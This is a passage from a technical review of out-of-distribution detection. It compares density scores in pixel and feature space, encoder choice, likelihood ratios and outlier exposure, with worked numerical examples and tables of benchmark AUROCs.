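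The ranking also doesn't hold for every encoder. Sun and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both tested the two scores on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with ImageNet as the training distribution and nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 7% of the OOD photographs and the Mahalanobis score accepted 18%. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 36% and the Mahalanobis score accepted 2%. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from how the two networks learned their features or from the detectors' settings.

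### The same kind of density model in both spaces

Comparing a distance on features with a density on pixels changes two things at once. Ding and colleagues removed one of them by fitting diffusion models in both spaces. As with a flow, the log-likelihood is the log density of a noise vector plus a correction for stretching, but here the stretching adds up along a smooth path from the data vector z(0) to the noise vector z(1):

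log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

Here f is the direction of travel at each point, and its divergence ∇·f measures how fast nearby paths spread apart.

Ding and colleagues trained their first model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, the same reversal Glow had shown seven years earlier. They trained the second on the features that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, computes from the same photographs. This model gave house numbers a lower likelihood and separated the two sets. They showed this only as a pair of histograms, but *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a similar model on the same two sets.

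This is the best evidence that the reversal comes from using pixel space rather than from likelihood itself. It does not isolate the cause, because ResNet-18, unlike the pixel model, was trained on CIFAR-10's labels, and its features have far fewer coordinates than the images.

Encoders that learn without labels help with the first problem. Ding and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features that each of three such encoders produced from ImageNet photographs, and tested on four OOD sets. They compared this method with the nearest-neighbour score and with the residual score, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. The table gives average AUROCs.

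| Encoder | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DINO | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| MAE | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Changing the encoder moves the result by almost thirty points, while changing the score moves it by three at most. DINO and MAE make an especially clean comparison because they have the same architecture and number of features, learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and differ only in their training task. DINO learns to produce matching features for different crops of one image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. Colour and texture help a model fill in patches, so MAE's features may keep some of pixel space's faults. The density model fitted to MAE's features had an AUROC of 0.89 on photographs of textures but only 0.41 on iNaturalist, which is worse than chance, as pixel densities are on house numbers.

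Distance between features tracks content only if the encoder's training made it do so. Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those "far from the training features" is therefore incomplete unless the definition also specifies the encoder.

What counts as content also depends on the field. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of healthy tissue as ID and images with tumours as OOD. The diffusion density reached an AUROC of 0.89 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, and 0.81 with a smaller encoder also trained on tissue. With DINO, which had seen only everyday photographs, it reached 0.61, and 97% of tumour images passed as ID at the 95% threshold. A pathologist looks for tumours in these images, but nothing in DINO's training taught it to distinguish them from healthy tissue.

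Results with supervised encoders were just as uneven. The density model averaged 0.95 on ViT-B/16 features and about 0.82 on features from three convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks' longer feature vectors are harder to model. Length can't be the full explanation, because the density model scored only 0.83 on features from DeiT, a transformer with the same architecture and number of features as ViT-B/16.

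Densities did behave better on features in one respect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had found that a flow that fits pixels worse can detect OOD images better. But when Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2's features with different settings, the models that fitted ID data more closely also detected OOD images more accurately.

### How well feature densities do on a standard benchmark

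Järve and colleagues tested their density on the OpenOOD suite, using the suite's ResNet-18 encoders so that every method had the same features. They also fitted a single Gaussian to those features as a simple baseline. Each cell gives the AUROC on near-OOD images, then on far-OOD images.

| Training data | Diffusion density | Single bell curve | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
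| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The diffusion density comes close to the best detectors in the suite on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200, which covers 200 of ImageNet's classes, it is barely better than chance and does worse than a single bell curve. A second score, which uses only the density of the noise vector at the end of the path, does somewhat better on ImageNet-200, at 0.59 and 0.71.

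The nearest-neighbour score did well on the same features, so the features did not cause that failure. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or needed longer training. Ding and colleagues' success with all 1,000 ImageNet classes is consistent with this, although they also had stronger encoders. Density is therefore still hard to estimate in feature space, but engineers can use simpler scores there that pixel space lacks. Järve and colleagues do prove that a perfect density would be the best possible score if OOD inputs were spread uniformly, which is an assumption about a second distribution.

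### Combining encoders that miss different things

If every encoder ignores something, one could use several. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted diffusion models to the features of three encoders: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions; DINOv2; and the classifier ResNet-50. CIFAR-10 was the training distribution. The OOD sets included images of house numbers, CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10C (CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption). The table shows results for the better of two versions of each encoder's density model, followed by two other detectors.

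| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, density | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2, density | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, density | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| All three combined | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Each encoder outperforms the others on one kind of shift and does badly on another. To combine them, Bhuyan converts each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images that score at least as low. The detector takes the smallest p-value across the encoders and flags the image if it falls below a threshold τ, so one low p-value is enough. Removing an encoder weakens detection of the shifts it handled well. Without CLIP, for example, the AUROC on house numbers falls from 0.95 to 0.83.

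Bhuyan proves that at any fixed τ this rule catches at least as many OOD inputs as the best single encoder, since the minimum is below τ whenever any p-value is. But false alarms add up in the same way. If three independent encoders each raise a false alarm on 5% of ID images, the combination does so on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. To get back to 5%, each encoder has to use a threshold of about 1.7%. This stricter threshold reduces sensitivity, which is why the combination does worse than the best single encoder in every column, while avoiding the worst results.

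Engineers can partly predict an encoder's blind spot without any OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise and measured how far the average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 4,171 for one version of the ResNet-50 model and by less than 100 for DINOv2. Ranking the six density models, two per encoder, by this drop gave exactly the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted images. Six models from three encoders are a small sample, and the test works only if the engineer guesses the right kind of corruption.

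The last row of the table counts against the idea that blind spots lie only in the encoder. With DINOv2's features, the density model scored 0.57 on corrupted images, while the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.87. The features must therefore contain a good deal of information about corruption that the density model did not use. Ding and colleagues found that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of score, but their OOD sets all contained new content, and on corruptions the choice of score mattered a great deal.

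Adding features can make detection worse. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, found that very expressive representations can miss even simple anomalies, and their theoretical model predicts that detection eventually gets worse as representations grow richer. For example, a detector might add up the squares of m independent standard normal features. The sum has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √(2m). An anomaly that moves one feature to 5 adds about 24 to the sum, which is more than five standard deviations with 10 features but only about half of one with 1,000. Reiss and colleagues conclude that someone has to guide the representation towards the attributes that matter, which requires some idea of what anomalies to expect.

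Bhuyan also collected results for recent detectors that use diffusion models on pixels but don't rely on likelihood alone. One of them hides parts of an image, has the model fill them in and measures how different the result looks. With CIFAR-10 as the training distribution, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on house numbers, better than the combined encoders, but only 0.61 on CIFAR-100. Most of the others showed a similar pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the training distribution, the same detector reached 0.98 on house numbers, while the combined encoders reached only 0.81. House numbers were the first well-known failure for pixel densities, but the best argument for features now comes from new classes photographed in a familiar style.

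### Perplexity and embeddings in text

The same choice arises for language models, where the input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it already is a density model of its input. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(x_l | x₁, …, x_{l−1}) )

L is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The logarithm of perplexity is the input-space score, −log p(x), divided by L. The feature-space score is a distance between embeddings, the vectors that the model computes for each token. Detectors commonly average the token embeddings into one vector per text, then apply the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score.

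In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The figures are AUROCs.

| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Company annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
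| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Here the input-space score beats both standard feature scores on average, the reverse of the result for images. One likely reason is that a token already carries meaning. A model has to follow the content to predict the next word, but it can predict a pixel well from the colours of neighbouring pixels.

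AP-OOD, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, also works on embeddings and does better than perplexity. They attribute the older scores' weakness to averaging the token embeddings. Suppose every ID text has one token embedding at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every OOD text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can distinguish them.

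AP-OOD learns a set of directions w_j. For each direction, it takes a weighted average of a text's tokens, with the most weight on those that point along w_j, and compares the result with the same average over the whole training corpus. The weights come from a softmax with sharpness β. At β = 0 they are equal, and the method reduces to the Mahalanobis score. In the example, suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, and the softmax gives the first 98% of the weight, so the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference, 3.7, separates the two kinds of text.

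AP-OOD's lead over perplexity is smaller at a working threshold, where AP-OOD accepts 56% of OOD texts and perplexity accepts 59%. Unlike perplexity, AP-OOD also has settings to choose. In their experiments without OOD training data, Hofmann and colleagues chose these settings by testing on other outlier text.

The paper's other experiments seem to favour embeddings more strongly, but they compare embeddings of the input with a score on the model's output, which is a different question. For a model that summarises BBC news articles, the Mahalanobis score on the input's embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.88, while the perplexity of the summary the model wrote had 0.64. An article can have many acceptable summaries, so the model's uncertainty about its wording is a weak sign that the article is unfamiliar. In translation, where the source sentence leaves less freedom, output perplexity scored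 0.72, about the same as the Mahalanobis score's 0.71.

Results on tabular data support the same conclusion as the input perplexities. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* reports that no learned representation did better than the original columns on such data. A column for age or blood pressure already measures something people care about, so an encoder has less to add than it does for pixels.

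## The case that density needs a second distribution to compare with

Even a column that measures something people care about can be recorded on more than one scale. A chemist can record a sample's acidity as a concentration of hydrogen ions or as pH, the negative logarithm of that concentration, and both numbers carry the same information. But changing the scale changes the densities, and can reverse which of two samples has the higher density.

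Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this fact to argue against every score that uses density alone, whether in pixel space or feature space. Their argument assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, so better training would not fix the problem.

### How a change of scale reorders densities

Take photographs described only by their brightness x, and suppose the training density is p(x) = e⁻ˣ for x above zero, so that dim photographs are common and bright ones rare. If someone replaces x by f(x), the density needs the same correction for stretching that a flow applies:

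new density at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The natural logarithm has the derivative 1/x, so moving to a logarithmic scale multiplies the density by x.

| | Photograph at x = 0.4 | Photograph at x = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Density on the brightness scale | 0.670 | 0.202 |
| Stretch applied by the logarithm | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Density on the logarithmic scale | 0.268 | 0.323 |

The brighter photograph has a lower density than the dimmer one on the first scale and a higher density on the second. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the photographs, but it spreads dim ones apart and squeezes bright ones together.

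Le Lan and Dinh object to this by comparing detectors with classifiers. People train classifiers on bitmaps, JPEG files and even encrypted images, and the correct label is the same in every format. With unlimited data and capacity, a classifier should assign the same label whichever format it receives. Le Lan and Dinh argue that in the same ideal setting, a detector's output should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Density-based detectors violate this principle, and the brightness example is a mild case.

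A change of coordinates can give every input the same density. Let u = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the share of training photographs dimmer than x. The derivative of this map is e⁻ˣ, which equals p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. The two photographs now sit at 0.33 and 0.80 and have equal density. A typicality test also accepts every input, because every log density equals the average. For images, the map replaces each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones.

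Stretching the axis can also produce any ranking. To give each input x a chosen density s(x), we stretch the axis around x by p(x)/s(x), and the correction gives p(x) ÷ (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x). This works as long as s stays above some positive constant. For example, stretching the axis 6.7 times around the photograph at 0.4 gives it a density of 0.1, and shrinking the axis to 0.22 of its length around the photograph at 1.6 gives it a density of 0.9. In an image with thousands of coordinates, changing one coordinate is enough.

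Fixing the final distribution in advance does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two inputs, some continuous invertible map exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. To build the map, they find a small region that contains both points, flatten the density inside it, and rotate the points half a turn around their midpoint, with the rotation fading out towards the edge. Rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform there, and undoing the flattening restores the original distribution. Two flows can therefore both turn images into standard normal noise perfectly, yet one can place a given photograph at the centre of the noise and the other can place it in the typical shell.

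Li and colleagues find a related weakness in typicality, which is that whether a point looks typical depends on the quantity someone chooses to check. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector whose coordinates all equal 1 lies √3,072 from the centre of a standard normal distribution. This puts it in the shell, so its length looks typical, but the average of its coordinates is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0. The centre itself has the expected average, but its length of 0 is far from typical.

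Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour values. Of the 15,625 pixels in their picture, nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels. But the blacks fill a thousand times as much of colour space as the white does, so both have a density of about 0.001, against 0.0001 for the grey. A density or typicality test therefore flags only the grey. This is correct about frequency, since the grey pixels are the rarest, but it doesn't match what people find odd.

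### Replies from features, zero density and prior knowledge

An encoder's features are also coordinates, so the same argument applies to them. Le Lan and Dinh consider the best possible case, an encoder that keeps only relevant information and gives each meaningful attribute its own feature. A feature that measures an animal's size could equally measure the logarithm of that size, and the order of the densities would change, as it did for brightness. Encoder training rarely determines such choices of scale, yet they can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector failed until they rescaled the feature vectors.

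Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out a limit to the argument. An input that the training distribution can never produce has zero density, and zero divided by any stretch is still zero, so the input stays at the bottom of every ranking. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density above zero everywhere. They grant that CIFAR-10 and house numbers may never coincide, but reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of images would make the distributions overlap. The two sides disagree about the true distribution, which nobody knows. The density models in use give every image positive density, so their rankings depend on the scale whichever side is right.

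A second limit is that digital images are discrete. There are finitely many of them, so each has a probability instead of a density, and relabeling the images doesn't change the probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede this, but note that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. Li and colleagues give the example of a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which half the animals are dogs. If a model assigns probabilities to breeds, each dog breed has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20, so every dog looks a hundred times as unusual as every cat. If it assigns probabilities to species, dogs and cats look equally ordinary. A detector for other animals should use species, but that can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

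Defenders of density can also answer that choosing coordinates is a legitimate use of prior knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh admit that photographs are rarely stored on a scale contrived to fool a detector. They also accept that a good representation helps a classifier learn. But the choice of representation should matter less to a classifier as data accumulate, until any representation leads to the same labels. It still affects a density score however much data there are, because the data can determine p on a given scale but not which scale to use.

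This reply has some force, because Ding and colleagues found that encoders that capture content improve detection. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the training distribution alone defines what is out-of-distribution. The verdict then also depends on a judgement about scale, and default inputs seldom reflect a judgement made for this purpose. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to a reference picture, the Shirley Card, for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection.

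### The ratio that survives a change of scale

Changing the scale divides every density at a given point by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio of two densities there. Suppose OOD photographs come from a brighter source with density q(x) = 0.5e^(−x/2).

| | x = 0.4 | x = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| q/p on the brightness scale | 0.409 / 0.670 = 0.611 | 0.225 / 0.202 = 1.113 |
| q/p on the logarithmic scale | 0.164 / 0.268 = 0.611 | 0.359 / 0.323 = 1.113 |

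On both scales, the brighter photograph is the one more likely to have come from the other source.

The likelihood ratio is also the best possible score against a known alternative. A detector flags some set of inputs R. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that p assigns to R, and its catch rate is the probability that q assigns to R. Flagging a small region around x costs false alarms in proportion to p(x) and gains catches in proportion to q(x). A detector with a limited budget of false alarms should therefore start where q(x)/p(x) is highest. The Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 makes this exact:

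1. Let R* contain every input with q(x)/p(x) ≥ λ, and let R be any other set with no more false alarms than R*.
2. The quantity q(x) − λp(x) is zero or positive inside R* and negative outside it, so its total over R* is at least its total over R.
3. Rearranging gives catches(R*) − catches(R) ≥ λ × [false alarms(R*) − false alarms(R)], and the right-hand side is at least zero.

The argument works for every budget, so no other score can have a higher AUROC.

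At a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio in the brightness example flags photographs brighter than 3.00 and catches 22% of those from the brighter source. Density on the brightness scale happens to flag the same photographs. Density on the logarithmic scale catches only 11%, because most of its false alarms are extremely dim photographs.

Zhang and Wischik add a Bayesian argument. If a share α of all inputs comes from q, then

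P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · q(x)/p(x)))

This probability rises with the ratio, so thresholding either one gives the same detector. The probability for the photograph at 1.6 is 53% if half of all inputs are OOD and about 0.1% if one in a thousand is. Computing such a probability from a density also requires q and α.

The ratio also works in the earlier example of a wide and a narrow normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, where density failed even with a perfect model. At a distance r from the centre, log q(x)/p(x) is about 2,129 − 1.5r², which is about +977 for a typical OOD input and −2,479 for a typical ID one. The ratio therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly. Zhang and Wischik use a one-dimensional version of this example to argue that the high likelihood of house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model is not a paradox.

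They still accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, meaning unusual draws from the training distribution. In their view, OOD detection instead means deciding whether an input came from a different distribution, and the answer depends on what that distribution is like. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to outliers too. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) includes their conclusion that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

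### Earlier detectors as ratios with different stand-ins

Since q is rarely available, a detector needs a substitute for it. Zhang and Wischik show that several detectors already contain one, including some that their inventors presented as corrections to density.

| Detector | Stand-in for q |
|---|---|
| Low density, as Bishop proposed | A constant, the same for every input |
| Comparison with a general image model | A broad collection of other images |
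| Background correction, by Ren and colleagues | Training images with random changes that destroy the object and keep the background |
| Complexity correction, by Serrà and colleagues | Images weighted by how well a standard program compresses them |
| Comparison with a local model | A model of the same training images that can see only small patches |
| Uncertainty of a classifier's labels | Training images reweighted towards those with uncertain labels |

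Ren and colleagues' correction assumes that the object x_S and the background x_B vary independently, so that the density of an image is p(x_S) · p(x_B). A second model, trained on the randomly altered images, learns much the same background density but a different object density. Dividing the first model's density by the second's cancels the background and leaves a ratio for the object alone. The correction fails if the random changes also disturb the background.

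The complexity correction compares the trained density model with a general-purpose compressor. Let L(x) be the size of the compressed image in bits. Serrà and colleagues' score is log₂ p(x) + L(x), the number of bits the model would save over the compressor, and a low score suggests that the image is out of distribution. On average, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 7,300 bits for a house number and 10,600 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Suppose the compressor needs 12,000 bits for the house number and 18,000 for the photograph. The model then saves 4,700 bits on the house number and 7,400 on the photograph. The photograph now scores as more familiar because the model has learned patterns in such photographs that the compressor doesn't use.

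The last row of the table shows how easily a detector can be read as a likelihood ratio. Zhang and Wischik turn label uncertainty, measured as the entropy H of the class probabilities, into a ratio by setting q(x) proportional to e^H · p(x). The density then cancels, leaving only e^H. The same method turns any positive score s(x) into a likelihood ratio, with q(x) proportional to s(x) · p(x), so taking this form is not evidence that a detector works. Writing a detector this way does give an implied q whose plausibility one can check, but Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what the q behind label uncertainty looks like.

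Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this kind of examination to detectors that reshape a network's features before scoring them. Some cut off very large feature values, and others set small values to zero. Mondal and colleagues specify an OOD distribution, then compute the reshaping that best separates it from the training features while keeping little other information. The best reshaping depends on the assumed distribution. Setting small values to zero suits OOD features with heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values, while cutting off large values suits noisier OOD data. Engineers who chose one of these rules by trial and error were therefore making an unstated assumption about q.

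### Choosing a space is choosing an alternative

If q is constant, ranking inputs by q(x)/p(x) is the same as ranking them by low density. Järve and colleagues use this to prove that density is the best possible score when OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Their proof extends an observation by Bishop, who derived the density threshold from the same assumption. Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary, because density ranks inputs correctly whenever the ratio falls as p rises. In the brightness example, q is proportional to the square root of p, so density on the brightness scale gave the optimal detector.

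But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale. If OOD photographs were spread evenly over brightness, they would be ten times as common between 1 and 10 as between 0.1 and 1, whereas if they were spread evenly over the logarithm of brightness, they would be equally common in both ranges. An engineer who thresholds density on either scale gets the detector that is optimal when OOD photographs are uniform on that scale, even if the engineer never considered that assumption.

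Järve and colleagues suspect that a space can always be transformed so that OOD data become uniform, but they leave the question to future work. Le Lan and Dinh's flattening map already does this if it is applied to q instead of p and q is positive throughout a convex region. In the brightness example, the map is v = 1 − e^(−x/2). In the new coordinate, the OOD density is 1 everywhere and the training density is p/q, which is 1.64 for the photograph at 0.4 and 0.90 for the one at 1.6. Low training density in this space is therefore the same as a high likelihood ratio q/p. However, constructing the map requires q, so finding the right space is the same task as finding the right alternative distribution.

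An image drawn from a uniform distribution over pixel values almost always looks like television static. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that thresholding a perfect density p(x) is equivalent to using an ideal classifier that separates training images from such noise. The classifier's estimated probability that an image belongs to the training distribution is p(x)/(p(x) + λ), where λ depends on how much noise it was trained on. This probability ranks images in the same order as p(x). They consider it unreasonable to expect a network to learn much about other natural images from telling certain natural images apart from noise.

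Using density on features means assuming instead that OOD inputs spread evenly over the feature space. If the encoder responds to content, these inputs are unfamiliar combinations of content, which are closer than static to what most people fear. This is still an assumption, and it differs between encoders, which would help explain why CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 each did best on a different kind of shift in Bhuyan's experiments.

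### Better density models that detect worse

If the ratio is the right quantity, a better model of p doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. They model the ID data with a normal distribution with an adjustable mean μ and flag inputs with low density. The table shows the results for a few values of μ.

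| Model's mean μ | Average log-likelihood lost on ID data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 (the true value) | 0 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |

The correct model flags low values of x as OOD, although they are even rarer among OOD data than among ID data. Moving the model's mean to the left stops this, because the model then almost always ranks larger values as more anomalous, as the likelihood ratio does. Detection is best in the limit where the mean goes to minus infinity and the fit becomes infinitely bad. But a worse fit does not generally improve detection. The models with means of 1 and −1 fit equally badly, yet only the one with a mean of −1 is nearly optimal, and the other is useless.

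Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give the general rule behind such cases. If the in-distribution density p and the OOD density q overlap, a wrong model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x) would detect OOD inputs as well as any method can. A fitting error therefore helps detection to the extent that it has the effect of dividing p by q. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the distributions overlap in real image sets, while Li and colleagues take it as a reason to stop using density.

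Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained networks. They fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis score to the features that a ResNet-50 computes from ImageNet photographs, then gradually moved its covariance matrix from its measured value towards the identity matrix, which ignores how much each feature varies. As they did so, the fit to ID data steadily worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, steadily improved.

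The pattern was less regular with pixels. They trained RealNVP, a flow made of coupling layers, in several sizes on celebrity portraits and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The AUROC was poor for the versions with the worst fit, rose as the fit improved, and eventually fell. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a much more capable image generator, using its training loss as the score. It did fairly well on nature photographs from iNaturalist but failed badly on photographs of textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on that set.

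Other results suggest the opposite. Ding and colleagues found that closer fits on DINOv2 features were associated with better detection, and Järve and colleagues compared several density estimators on ResNet-18 features. The figures are AUROCs on near-OOD images.

| Density estimator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
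| Single normal distribution | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Järve and colleagues conclude that better estimators detect better, except on ImageNet-200. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the single normal distribution outperforms the more flexible mixture in every column. These findings are consistent with the likelihood-ratio account, which predicts no fixed relation between fit and detection. Under that account, a closer fit should help where OOD features are spread fairly evenly, and can hurt where they cluster in regions that the training data also occupy. The findings do count against a general claim that better density models make worse detectors.

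### Building the alternative from outliers

The obvious objection to the ratio is that nobody knows q. An engineer who could describe the OOD inputs in advance would have little need for a general detector, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no score beats chance against every possible alternative. Researchers still raise this objection. *The Signal in the Noise* cites the need for a second model, which is hard to construct and takes a lot of compute to run, as a drawback of ratio tests. Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation the best method in theory but notes that the ratio does not fully solve its practical problems, because users must first discover the background statistics of their data.

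Altering the training images is the easiest way to get a stand-in for the second distribution, but the altered images may not resemble the OOD inputs that later arrive. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that detectors trained with such artificial outliers fail on certain OOD sets.

The main alternative is to use real images from other sources as outliers. This also removes the need to model either density, because one can train a classifier to tell training images from outliers. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its ideal output for "outlier" is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which rises with q(x)/p(x). The method also works on features. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies it to the feature vector at each pixel, with auxiliary outliers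 in place of the unknown q.

Engineers can build the same comparison into an ordinary classifier by adding an "other" class for the outliers. The idea is old, and *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) already warned that a model would have to become far more complex to capture the diversity of such a class. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an "other" class made of pictures from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, and tested it on unseen OOD sets. They scored inputs both by the probability of the "other" class alone and by the highest probability among the ten ordinary classes. The second score is the estimated probability that an image is ID multiplied by the classifier's confidence in its label. The figures are FPR95, where lower is better.

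| OOD images | Ordinary classifier | "Other" class alone | Combined with label confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Classrooms | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Tiny web images | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Average of all seven sets | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The average, which also includes two kinds of artificial noise, improved greatly. The problem of detecting house numbers, the classic failure of pixel densities, was almost eliminated, although the training outliers included no house-number set. But the "other" class made detection worse on CIFAR-100, whose images are the most similar to the training data, possibly because CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs share a source and a format. A network that has learned to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages may classify anything that looks like a CIFAR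 picture as familiar.

Label confidence reduced the damage because it depends less on the chosen outliers. Outlier exposure gets a similar benefit without an extra class. It trains the classifier to divide its probability equally among the known classes when given an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal classifier's confidence under this training is also a mixture of the ID estimate and the label confidence. Outlier exposure accepted 15% of OOD images on average and 54% of CIFAR-100 images.

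Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using small ImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets with new content, but accuracy on altered images fell. Detection did not improve on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they suggest differ too much from natural photographs for the training outliers to help.

Their test of the added class used much narrower data, which makes the effect easy to see. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class. The failure is partly due to the design, since two classes are a very small sample of everything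 that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. But the same weakness appeared on CIFAR-100 when the "other" class was made up of varied photographs from OpenImages.

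## The case for defining it by the model's errors

Nobody can collect an example of everything a camera might see, so an "other" class will always have gaps. Some safety engineers avoid this problem by defining the detector's task by the model's errors, so that it should flag an input when the deployed model will fail on it. A driver or a doctor needs a warning when the model is about to give a wrong answer, and it matters little to them which distribution the input came from.

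Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue for defining the detection target by the model's errors in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They regard OOD detection as a proxy for error detection, since networks usually do worse on data unlike their training data. But a detector that rejects only unfamiliar inputs can reject some that the model gets right, which makes the system less available, and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

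They illustrate the problem by brightening CIFAR-10 test images and measuring the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier.

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% | 55% | 38% |

No point on this scale marks where images stop being in-distribution. Even the original test images are not clearly in-distribution, because a new image is almost never a weighted average of training images. A detector that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard four correct answers for every error it prevented. By contrast, the model's scope, the set of inputs it classifies correctly, has a sharp boundary once someone has supplied the correct labels.

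### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

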